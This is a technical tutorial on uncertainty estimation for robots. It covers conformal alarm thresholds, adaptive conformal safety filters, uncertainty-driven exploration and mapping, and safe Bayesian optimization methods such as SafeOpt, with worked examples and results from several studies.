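The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show where to set the threshold. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. An engineer who can accept false alarms on 5% of good predictions should look at the share of bad predictions flagged at that false-alarm rate.

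A terrain classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes at 90% are correct. To calculate the calibration error, the engineer groups predictions with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if 80 of 100 predictions made at 90% are correct, the gap is 0.10. If 30 of 50 predictions made at 60% are also correct, the gap for that group is 0, and the calibration error across both groups is 0.067. For numerical predictions, the engineer can check how often the true value falls inside the predicted range.

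A model can be well calibrated without ranking its predictions well, and vice versa. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always assigns 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. Ensemble disagreement may rank predictions well, but a variance of 1.04 is not a probability, so it can't be compared with an observed frequency. Conformal prediction makes such a number interpretable by comparing it with scores from familiar runs.

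### Deriving the conformal threshold

The engineer records N trajectories in familiar conditions and keeps them out of training. Each trajectory gets a single score, and the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The robot then makes one more run in the same conditions. If nothing distinguishes this run from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the combined order.

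Suppose the threshold is the k-th smallest of the N recorded scores. The new score exceeds it only by landing in one of the top N + 1 − k positions, which has a probability of

(N + 1 − k) / (N + 1).

To keep this at or below a chosen false alarm rate α, k must be at least (1 − α)(N + 1). Rounding up to a whole number gives the rule:

k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, k = 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new run in familiar conditions has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

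With 19 trajectories, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. With 18, the formula gives 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. Only an infinite threshold would satisfy the 5% bound, so the alarm would never sound. For the same reason, a 1% bound needs at least 99 trajectories.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the rule works with any model and any score, including the variance of an ensemble or of repeated dropout passes. The rule also does not assume a particular shape for the score distribution.

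### Why a whole trajectory gets one score

The derivation requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Scores from runs that start independently under the same conditions meet this requirement, but scores from steps within a run do not, because a robot that is uncertain on a patch of gravel will probably still be on the gravel, and still uncertain, a moment later. A log of 10,000 steps from 20 runs therefore provides much less evidence than 10,000 independent measurements.

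*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, smooths each run's scores over a rolling 50-step window and keeps the highest value. A threshold set on these maximums limits the share of familiar runs that contain any alarm. A 5% false-alarm rate per step would be far less useful, since a 200-step run would average ten false alarms. UNISafe uses a high quantile of each run's scores instead of the maximum, so a few noisy steps have less influence.

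The calibration runs also need to be about as long as the runs the threshold will be used for. An hour of driving is much more likely to produce a high maximum than a minute is, so a threshold calibrated on one-minute runs is likely to be too low for hour-long ones.

### What the 5% bound covers

The bound limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the share of unfamiliar situations that the robot misses. If the score were a random number, the conformal threshold would still hold false alarms to 5%, but the alarm would also catch only about 5% of unfamiliar runs. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but its usefulness depends on the score. An engineer therefore needs separate unfamiliar runs to measure how many the alarm catches.

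The 5% bound also holds only on average over all familiar conditions. Suppose 5% of a warehouse robot's runs are on wet floors and the rest on dry ones. An alarm that sounded on every wet run and never on a dry one would meet the bound but be useless on wet floors. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating each group separately. Each group then needs at least 19 calibration trajectories of its own for a 5% bound.

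### When the robot learns or moves

A new site breaks exchangeability because the new runs no longer come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Worn hardware or drifting sensors can also break it, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* recommends refitting the threshold when either occurs.

Reweighting the calibration runs can correct for a change in the mix of inputs. If half the runs took place at night but the robot will work mostly at night, the engineer can give the night runs more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this restores the guarantee if the change in the mix is known and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. It would not help with worn actuators, which change that relation.

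A robot that is still learning needs a safety margin to choose its path, but the right margin depends on the errors it will make on that path. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and recalibrates with new runs after each policy update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. To carry the guarantee over to the next policy between recalibrations, it adds an offset that bounds how far the scores could shift. A large offset makes the robot more cautious.

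Changing the threshold can invalidate the calibration, because a filter that intervenes at different moments produces different runs. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies cruise control, concludes that after such a change the filter must be recalibrated or the shift in the data bounded some other way. A stricter threshold may also not be safer. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), stricter switching to a learned backup policy did not steadily reduce violations. The likely reasons are that the backup policy took over in states missing from its training data, where it sometimes behaved unsafely, and that the results varied by chance, since there were only 50 trials.

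### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the exchangeability assumption and correct the threshold as data arrive. At each step the robot predicts what will happen and puts a bound on its error, taken from a high quantile of past errors. It then observes the outcome. If the error exceeded the bound, the step counts as a miss, and errₜ is 1; otherwise errₜ is 0. The update is

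αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the working rate that selects the quantile, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which raises the next bound.

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take the working rate from 0.2 to zero, where the bound becomes infinite. A larger step size γ makes the bound react faster but also fluctuate more.

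Over T steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT),

whatever the data are. Starting from a working rate of 0.2, this comes to 17/T. After 100 steps the miss rate could still be 17 percentage points off target, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point takes 1,700 steps, or nearly two minutes for a robot that makes 15 decisions a second.

This long-run average doesn't restrict when the misses happen, so they could all fall in the few seconds when the robot is passing a person. An infinite bound also counts as a success, so a robot could reach its target partly by using uninformative bounds. The method also needs an outcome for every prediction, but a robot that rejects an action never observes what that action would have done.

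Adapting the wrong quantity can silence an alarm where the robot most needs it. Suppose a robot applied the update directly to an alarm for unfamiliar situations, with a 5% target, and counted every alarm as a miss. At an entirely unfamiliar site, the threshold would rise until the alarm sounded on only about 5% of steps. Adapting a bound on prediction error avoids this, because larger errors then make the robot more cautious.

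### Adaptive thresholds in safety filters

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the method to decide when a backup policy should take over. Its filter, ACoFi, uses a learned function to estimate how safe each proposed action is. After each step, it calculates a new estimate from the latest observation and records how much the earlier one overestimated safety. The task policy keeps control only if the estimated safety of its proposed action exceeds a threshold that rises with these past overestimates.

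An experiment compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold on a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

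In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 140 to 36 per thousand at the same 20% target. It reached 1.20 goals per run, about as many as the fixed threshold (1.16) but far fewer than the unfiltered policy (5.92). Both tests counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety estimate fell below its limit, whether or not there was a collision, so they relied on the same learned function as the filter.

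*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) constructs a case in which that reliance fails. A simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved one and a half times as fast as in training. ACoFi's measure of over-optimism stayed at zero for several steps because both estimates it compared came from the same faulty model. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement hardly changed either, and the car crashed under both filters.

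Their own filter compares the state predicted by the world model with the state inferred from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a distance, and the filter assumes the worst state within that distance of the next prediction. With this filter, the car turned away in time. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. However, it can respond only after an error appears, and each decision took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters.

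The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, so the case for the filter rests on the experiments. Cao and Bansal cap the distance with an ordinary conformal threshold, calibrated on 30 runs for the real arm. With their settings, the theorem guarantees only that in at least 75% of familiar runs, the error exceeds the distance on at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance for start-up. The theorem also assumes that runs are exchangeable. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's recovery movements can break this assumption if the calibration runs contain none.

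### How threshold setting goes wrong

Tuning on the test cases makes an alarm look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tries several scores and thresholds, picks the combination that catches the most of 20 icy runs, and reports the catch rate on those same runs. The catch rate will drop when the robot meets a different kind of unfamiliar ground. Holding back a few icy runs would not reveal this problem, because they resemble the rest. The engineer should set aside an entire kind of condition, such as loose gravel, and use it only for the final test. Fitting the threshold on normal runs alone, as in the study of two-armed robots, reduces this risk, but an engineer can still choose the score to suit the test cases.

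With too few trajectories, the threshold depends heavily on which ones the engineer happened to record. The 5% bound applies to the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have recorded, and the actual rate for one set varies around that average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as about α(1 − α)/(N + 2). With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and the actual rate has about a one in 40 chance of exceeding 10%. With 19 trajectories, that chance is about one in seven. A threshold that jumps when the engineer leaves out a few runs or records a new set is a sign of too few trajectories.

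Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. Collecting them would take a robot 33 hours at two minutes a run. An engineer with only 99 examples could set the threshold at the largest score instead of the 95th smallest. The chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 5% would then be below 1%, but the alarm would catch fewer unfamiliar runs.

A threshold kept after retraining may no longer fit the scores. Extra data usually bring the members of an ensemble closer together, so the old threshold may be too high to trigger the alarm in unfamiliar places. If engineers train on the calibration runs and then reuse them to set the threshold, the model's scores on those runs will be unusually low. This makes the threshold too low and causes false alarms on new familiar runs. Testing a fresh batch of familiar runs can reveal either problem. With a 5% threshold,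 about five runs in a hundred should trigger the alarm, so none or fifteen would be a strong reason to recalibrate.

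## Choosing where to explore

A robot that explores to learn tries to collect as much useful data as possible with limited time and battery. Most methods for such exploration rely on something else for safety, such as a simulator or a person who can stop the robot.

### Occupancy grids and information gain

Mapping is the easiest case because the robot can often learn about a place just by looking at it. An occupancy grid divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that each one contains an obstacle. Unobserved cells usually start at 0.5. If a sensor is right 90% of the time, one report of an obstacle multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. A second independent report raises it to 0.988.

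The entropy of a cell measures how much the robot still has to learn about it. As with the pit behind the boulder, a probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits.

Expected information gain is the average drop in entropy from an observation, calculated before the robot makes it. One reading of the unknown cell moves it from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Either result reduces its entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Another reading of a cell already at 0.9 has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. This reading has an 18% chance of contradicting the first, which would return the cell to 0.5 and raise its entropy to 1 bit. A single observation can therefore leave the robot less certain than before, although the expected gain is never negative.

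These figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent. A laser that passes through a glass door will give the same wrong reading every time from the same spot, and the grid will soon show the doorway as almost certainly free. More readings from that spot won't help, but a reading from another angle or a different sensor might.

### Frontiers

A frontier is a border between grid cells the robot knows to be free and cells it has not observed. In frontier-based exploration, which Brian Yamauchi introduced in 1997, the robot drives to a frontier, scans, updates its grid and repeats until it can reach no more frontiers.

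Suppose the robot can choose between two frontiers, and its sensor will settle every unknown cell behind the one it visits.

| Frontier | Unknown cells | Distance | Gain | Gain per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 40 | 10 m | 40 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Near | 15 | 2 m | 15 bits | 7.5 bits |

A robot that ranks frontiers by gain alone chooses the far one, while a robot that ranks them by gain per metre chooses the near one. If the robot will visit both and they lie in opposite directions, it drives 14 metres if it starts with the near one and 22 if it starts with the far one. However, if its battery will last only 10 more metres, it should go straight to the far frontier, where it gains 40 bits instead of the 15 available at the near one.

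Dividing by distance also overrates tiny frontiers close to the robot. A single unknown cell 10 centimetres away scores 10 bits per metre, more than either frontier in the table. Engineers can correct this by adding a fixed amount to each distance to account for the time spent stopping and scanning. If a scan takes as long as driving 3 metres, the far frontier scores 40/13, or 3.1, and the near one 15/5, or 3.0, so the far frontier now ranks higher.

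### How position error limits a route

A map can only be as accurate as the robot's estimate of where it was when it took each reading. Errors in measured distance and heading build up as the robot drives. A one-degree heading error misplaces an object 10 metres away by 17 centimetres, or more than three cells on a 5-centimetre grid.

This limits how far the robot can usefully drive into unknown space. Suppose its position error grows by 2 centimetres for every metre it travels, and its planner needs the error to stay below 25 centimetres. The robot can then travel 12.5 metres before it has to recognize a place it has already mapped. It could reach the far frontier but explore only 2.5 metres beyond it.

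When a robot recognizes a place it has already mapped, it can measure the error that has built up in its estimated position and correct the positions along its whole route. A route that passes old landmarks may therefore produce a better map than one that covers more new ground. Active SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) methods account for this when choosing a route.

### Predicting the map beyond the frontier

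Counting unknown cells treats them all alike, but a doorway may lead to a cupboard or to a large hall. Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-driven Planner for Exploration and Navigation*, trained neural networks on the layouts of real buildings so that a robot could predict what lies out of sight. Their planner, UPEN, works in four steps:

1. It projects the robot's depth image onto a local grid, where many cells remain unknown.
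2. Four networks that started from different random weights each fill in the missing cells and update a global map of their own.
3. A path planner grows random branches from the robot's position and returns up to ten candidate paths.
4. UPEN picks the path whose cells have the highest average variance across the four maps. A separately trained policy then drives the robot along it, and the planner chooses again after 30 steps.

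UPEN covered an average of 113.0 square metres in 1,000 steps through simulated buildings absent from the training data, while frontier-based exploration covered 85.3. Both methods used the same predicted maps and the same driving policy, so the difference comes from how they chose where to go.

Position error removed much of UPEN's advantage. The next table shows results after 500 steps, first with exact positions and then with simulated noise. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true maps share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Occupancy Anticipation is another method that predicts unseen parts of the map, but it also estimates and corrects the robot's position.

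| Method | Correctly mapped area: exact / noisy | Overlap: exact / noisy |
|---|---|---|
| UPEN | 141.6 / 110.3 m² | 45.6% / 25.8% |
| Frontier-based exploration | 120.2 / 100.9 m² | 44.7% / 28.7% |
| Occupancy Anticipation | 96.5 / 94.1 m² | 35.0% / 33.0% |

With noise, UPEN still mapped the most area correctly, but it also mapped a lot of area wrongly, and its overlap was the lowest of the five methods compared.

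UPEN's uncertainty estimate also helped with reaching a destination. On routes with long detours, the driving policy alone reached its goal in 38.0% of attempts. Choosing intermediate goals with the predicted maps raised this to 43.0%, and adding a small bonus for paths that the networks disagreed about raised it further to 45.7%.

UPEN's score counts only the cells the robot would drive over, so a path along a familiar corridor scores low even if it ends with a view into an unknown hall. The more recent MapEx uses the walls in its predicted maps to estimate what the robot's sensor would see from each frontier. It then favours frontiers with a view of large areas where the predicted maps differ.

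### Rewarding disagreement about dynamics

To learn how it skids, a robot has to try actions whose results it can't predict well, and ensemble disagreement can identify those actions. Plan2Explore (2020) trains several small networks to predict what the robot's world model will encode next, and uses the variance of their mean predictions as the reward. A policy learns to collect this reward entirely in rollouts of the world model, so the robot can head for uncertain states it has never visited. Methods that measure novelty only on arrival have to find such states by chance. Plan2Explore uses no task reward while it explores.

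OPAX (optimistic active exploration), which Sukhija and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a firmer mathematical basis. If the model's uncertainty and the noise are both Gaussian, one more observation provides

½ log₂(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance)

bits of information about the dynamics. OPAX looks for trajectories along which the sum of such terms is large. This search is partly circular, because the robot needs a good dynamics model to plan its way to the places where its model is poor. OPAX deals with this by being optimistic. Among all the dynamics that fit the data so far, it plans with those that would let the robot reach the most informative states. If the real robot behaves differently, the failed attempt supplies data that correct the model.

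Sukhija and colleagues proved that epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as exploration continues, provided a Gaussian process can represent the dynamics. Their proof does not cover safety, and an optimistic robot may well attempt a manoeuvre just because its data do not rule out success.

### Using one ensemble to explore and then to drive

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, used an ensemble of five networks first to seek uncertainty and later to avoid it. The networks predict a car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn from its recent states and commands. Ten times a second, the controller simulates 5,000 random sequences of commands and favours those with the lowest cost. During exploration the cost is

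task cost − 100 × disagreement.

The task was to drive at 50 km/h without leaving a large flat area. Including this task in the cost function keeps exploration close to the kind of driving the car will later do. It also suggests when to stop exploring, because once the networks mostly agree, the task cost dominates and further exploration adds little.

The Jensen-Rényi divergence measures the disagreement. It is related to mutual information but uses a different definition of entropy, which gives an exact formula for the Gaussian case that is quick to calculate.

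Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Land Rover with noisy sensors. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, after which an assumed human supervisor stopped the car and the networks trained on the new data. The longest test had 300 runs, or two and a half hours of driving. They then put the resulting models to work on a race track with five sharp curves, without any reward or penalty for uncertainty, and compared four ways of collecting the data:

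- **Disagreement, planned one second ahead.** This model completed the most laps and kept improving as data accumulated. The car had taught itself to drift, which it needed to do in the sharpest corners.
- **Disagreement, one step ahead.** This model never completed a lap. The car had pursued small gains near its current state and collected little data at high turning rates.
- **Random commands.** The data covered about as large a range of states and actions as planned disagreement did, but the car exceeded its stability limit far more often on the track. The size of the range that the data cover is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are.
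- **Total variance, planned one second ahead.** This model improved for about 100 runs and then became steadily worse.

For deployment, Kim and colleagues replaced the disagreement reward with a penalty on total uncertainty. A robot has no reason to seek out noise while exploring, but once deployed it should avoid unpredictable results whatever their cause. They added an elevation map to the networks' inputs and tested the penalty on a simulated off-road course with large bumps.

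| Penalty on uncertainty | Highest roll rate (rad/s) | Highest pitch acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.46 | 12.78 |
| Proportional | 2.06 | 8.02 |
| Proportional, plus a large penalty above a threshold | 1.56 | 5.91 |
| Large penalty above a much lower threshold | 1.60 | 6.93 |

Without a penalty, the car drove over the bumps and eventually overturned. The proportional penalty kept it off some of them, but it still drove over the largest. When a threshold was added, the car slowed down and went around. However, the highest pitch rate did not improve. It was 1.10 rad/s without a penalty and 1.15 rad/s with the combined penalty.

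Nearly all this evidence comes from simulation. The paper reports that the deployment method transferred successfully to real off-road vehicles but gives no measurements from them, and the exploration took place only in simulators.

### Attraction to noise

The car rewarded for total variance became worse. Kim and colleagues think it kept collecting the same ordinary driving data, which earned a reward every time because collecting more data does not reduce sensor noise. The networks then fitted those data more and more closely, at the expense of the rarer manoeuvres that mattered on the track. The comparison used a single random seed, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

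The corridor example shows how this happens. The table applies three possible rewards to the same five predictions as before.

| Place | Total variance | Information gain (bits) | Jensen-Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.044 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.08 | 2.38 | 1.52 |
| Familiar but noisy | 1.044 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

When the reward is total variance, the unfamiliar place and the noisy one are almost equally attractive at first. After enough visits, the reward drops to about 0.04 in the unfamiliar place but stays above 1 in the noisy one. From then on, the robot earns the most by going back to the noisy place, where it has nothing left to learn. The other two rewards are close to zero in the noisy place from the start.

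Rewarding epistemic uncertainty only partly solves the problem, because noise also slows learning. If the robot averages n independent readings with noise variance σ², the average has a variance of σ²/n. After ten readings, this epistemic variance is 0.104 in the noisy place and 0.004 in a quiet one. A robot rewarded for epistemic variance alone would need 26 times as many readings in the noisy place before the two rewards were equal. The information gain formula divides the epistemic variance by the noise variance, so it gives 0.07 bits in both places after ten readings.

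That division works only if the estimate of the noise is right. The noise estimate from Jiménez and colleagues' ensemble included the ensemble's own systematic error, and a robot using such an ensemble would neglect a place where it still had a lot to learn. Similarly, the car model's three state variables leave out roll, pitch and gear changes, so the effects of these omitted factors can look random. Giving the networks the last four states and commands instead of only the latest reduced the average prediction error from 0.062 to 0.045, but a longer history also gives the robot many more combinations to explore.

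Some of what a robot can learn is useless for its task. A robot with a camera may keep watching a television because each new programme shows images that its model has not yet learned to predict. This uncertainty is epistemic, but reducing it will not help the robot move around the room. The robot therefore also needs some measure of what is relevant to its task, such as the task cost that kept the car's exploration close to useful driving.

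### Looking again at doubtful objects

A robot can also use uncertainty to decide which objects need another look. DAAAM, a robot memory system from MIT, uses a vision-language model to caption the objects the robot passes and stores the captions in a 3D map. MIT's *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?* explains that DAAAM annotates each object only once so that it can keep up with the robot. A bad caption from a distant or blurred view therefore stays in the map. Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?* gives the example of a grey chimney that the system described as a squirrel on a rooftop.

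Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, extend the system so that it can find and correct such entries. Their version, UQ-DAAAM, captions each object from three views and turns each caption into a vector of length 1 that represents its meaning. The uncertainty score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span. If every pair of captions has a similarity c, the squared volume is

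(1 − c)²(1 + 2c),

which is 0.028 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.5 for a similarity of 0.5. Captions made of words to which the vision-language model gave low probabilities raise the score further.

If the score is above a threshold, UQ-DAAAM captions up to two more views from images the robot has already recorded, favoring those in which the object is large and central. A language model then merges the captions, giving the added views priority over the original ones. If only the original views conflict, it keeps both possibilities, such as "white or gray".

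The paper reports that UQ-DAAAM resolved ambiguities in 92.3% of the objects it had flagged as uncertain, with at most two extra descriptions each. Infobae's *Un nuevo sistema del MIT permite que los robots detecten y corrijan* (2026) instead reports about 92% of the objects around the robot, with an average of two extra descriptions. In seven recorded outdoor sequences, the system flagged 6,324 of 18,298 objects and gave them 1.32 extra views on average. If the 92.3% applies to all the flagged objects, the system resolved about 5,800, or 32% of the total.

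Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on separate calibration data so that it would flag the most uncertain 20% of objects, but it flagged 34.6% in these sequences. The new scenes were probably harder to describe than those in the calibration data.

"Resolved" means only that the score fell below the threshold, and extra captions can lower the score even when they add no agreement. With three captions and a similarity of 0.5 between every pair, the squared volume is 0.5. Adding a fourth caption with the same similarity to the others reduces it to 0.31. UQ-DAAAM normalizes its scores, but unless this corrects for the number of captions, part of the improvement may come from having more of them. The comparison with random refinement, which resolved only 5.6%, does not rule this out, because that method spread its extra views over all objects and gave no extra views to many of the uncertain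 ones.

Tests of the finished memory are better evidence. A language model used the memory to answer questions, and its accuracy on descriptive ones rose from 71.1% with DAAAM to 76.1% with UQ-DAAAM. Accuracy was 74.3% with the best alternative uncertainty score. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres overall, but rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest sequences.

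OKDIARIO's *Confundía una chimenea con una ardilla* says the researchers proved mathematically that their rule finds the best images. The proof assumes that clearer views tend to lower the score more, and concludes that the clearest view is the most likely to lower it. An experiment supports the rule more directly, because choosing extra views of the same objects at random reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%.

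Captions can also agree and still be wrong, much as members of an ensemble can share an error. In one test, a better view of a bicycle rack led the vision-language model to describe it as a phone booth, yet the uncertainty score fell. Zhang and colleagues warn that low uncertainty does not prove that a description is correct.

UQ-DAAAM does not yet decide where the robot goes. It processed 13.5 images a second, faster than the camera supplied them, but captioned the extra views only as the program was shutting down. The researchers plan to have robots return to uncertain areas to take better pictures, according to РБК-Україна's *Роботи зможуть виправляти власні спогади*. Such a robot would have to weigh the value of a clearer picture against the distance to the object, as it does when choosing between frontiers.

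## Exploring without leaving the states known to be safe

Methods for exploring safely on a physical robot combine optimism about what the robot may learn with pessimism about safety. The robot rules out every option that would be unsafe in the worst case consistent with its data, then picks the remaining option that could teach it the most. OPAX is optimistic about learning but does not include the pessimistic safety check.

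### The lower confidence bound and the safe set

Let f(x) be the robot's safety margin at position x, which has to stay above zero. A model fitted to the robot's measurements, usually a Gaussian process, predicts a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that expresses epistemic uncertainty. The lower and upper confidence bounds are

l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).

The multiplier β is the number of standard deviations of error that the engineer allows for. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2, the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. The simplest safe set contains every position whose lower bound is above zero.

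Many methods also assume a limit L on how much the margin can change per metre, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. With this limit, a measurement in one place can show that the surrounding places are safe too. A new position x joins the safe set if some position z already in the set satisfies

l(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0,

where d(x, z) is the distance between them. The robot needs at least one position that it knows to be safe before it starts, because otherwise there is no z to build on.

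Suppose a rover drives in a straight line down into a crater. Its margin is the steepest slope it can hold minus the slope under its wheels, in units of ten degrees, so a margin of 1.0 means ten degrees to spare. An engineer assumes the margin changes by at most 0.5 per metre.

| Position of reading | Measured margin | Lower bound | Extra distance certified | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
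| 0 m | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.6 m | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 2.6 m | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 m | 2.8 m |

The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks. With a reading of 0.2, the rover could not certify any new ground, although it would probably still be safe there. Averaging four independent readings at 2.6 m would halve the uncertainty to 0.1, which would raise the lower bound to 0.2 and extend the safe set to 3.0 m.

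### When the margin changes faster than assumed

Now suppose the margin actually falls by 0.8 per metre from the start and every reading is exact. The margin reaches zero at 1.25 m, but the first reading has already certified everything up to 1.6 m as safe.

The rover could take readings all the way and still not detect the mistake in time. At 1.0 m it would read 0.2 ± 0.2, so the margin could be as high as 0.4. This is consistent with the first reading and the assumed rate, which imply a margin of at least 0.3 there. The readings would contradict the assumed rate only beyond 1.33 m, when the rover has already travelled 8 cm past the safe limit. An extra rule, to stop wherever the lower bound of the latest reading reaches zero, would have stopped it at 1.0 m.

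The rate can also change in a way that earlier readings don't predict. Suppose all three readings in the table are exact, but the crater wall steepens just past 2.6 m and the margin starts to fall by 2 per metre. The margin then reaches zero at 2.75 m, inside the certified 2.8 m. The extra rule would help only if the rover took a reading in the 10 centimetres between 2.65 and 2.75 m.

Assuming a higher rate is safer but slows the rover. If the limit is 1.0 per metre and the margin falls linearly between the values in the table, three readings would certify about 2.0 m instead of 2.8 m.

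### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a safe set to find the best setting for a machine without trying a dangerous one. Here x is a setting, such as the gains of a drone's flight controller, and f(x) measures how well the machine performs with it. A setting is unsafe if its performance falls below a threshold. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the loop that SafeOpt and its descendants share:

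1. Update the model with all measurements so far and calculate the bounds.
2. Work out the safe set.
3. Within it, find the points that could enlarge it.
4. Also within it, find the points that could be best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
5. Measure at whichever of the points from steps 3 and 4 has the widest gap between its bounds, then start again.

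*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to tuning robots, uses the upper bound for step 3. A safe point z could enlarge the set if u(z) − L · d(a, z) ≥ 0 for some point a outside it. After the rover's third reading, the position at 2.6 m passes this test, because a true margin of 0.5 there would certify the ground up to 3.6 m. The starting position fails, because even a true margin of 1.2 at 0 m would certify the ground only up to 2.4 m, which the rover has already passed. The method uses the upper bound only to choose where to measure among the points that the lower bound has certified as safe.

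A search that skipped step 3 could settle on the best setting in the original safe set and never find a better one just outside it. With step 3, SafeOpt provably approaches the best setting it can reach safely, and with high probability it tries no unsafe setting on the way, provided its parameters are right. It can still miss the best setting overall if unsafe settings separate that setting from the original safe set.

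The original SafeOpt checks every point on a grid, which limits it to a few parameters. With 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 points and six give a trillion.

### The dispute over smoothness

SafeOpt's guarantee requires the bounds to hold at every point and at every step of the search. One valid choice of β, which Fiedler and colleagues derive from earlier results, is

β = ‖f‖ + (R / √λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

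K, I and λ are the same as in the formula for a Gaussian process's variance. R is the scale of the measurement noise, and δ is the acceptable probability that the bounds ever fail. The determinant, det, grows as the robot measures more points and more varied ones. The kernel defines a family of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the true function f has to belong to it. The norm ‖f‖ measures how large and wiggly f is relative to the kernel.

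For a single measurement with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 3.9. With a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs, a function that reaches 1.0 has a norm of at least 1, so β is at least 4.9, compared with the 2 that gave the rover its ± 0.2. With β = 4.9, the uncertainty in the first reading is about ± 0.49, and the rover can certify 1.0 m from that reading instead of 1.6 m. It can certify only about 0.2 m if the norm is 5, and nothing if the norm is 7.

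The engineer therefore needs an upper bound on ‖f‖, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can rarely derive one from what they know about a real machine. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead set the bounds by rule of thumb. Such an implementation may still work well, but the safety proof does not cover it, so the evidence for its safety comes from tests.

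Fiedler and colleagues propose three repairs:

- **Real-β-SafeOpt** calculates β from recent, tighter bounds such as the formula above. This restores the guarantee but still requires a limit on the norm.
- **LoSBO** (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) does not need the norm for safety. It relies on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise, much as in the rover example. In simulations it was safe and performed better than the existing methods on several classes of function.
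- **LoS-GP-UCB** works on the same principle without a grid, so it can handle a moderately large number of parameters.

LoSBO replaces the norm, which few engineers could estimate, with a Lipschitz constant, which they can sometimes reason about. For example, a geologist may be able to say how quickly the slope of a crater wall changes, but is unlikely to know its norm. The Lipschitz constant is still an assumption. Measurements can prove it too low, as they eventually did for the rover, but they can't prove it high enough for places the robot has not visited. The approach has found some practical use. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites a version for automotive control.

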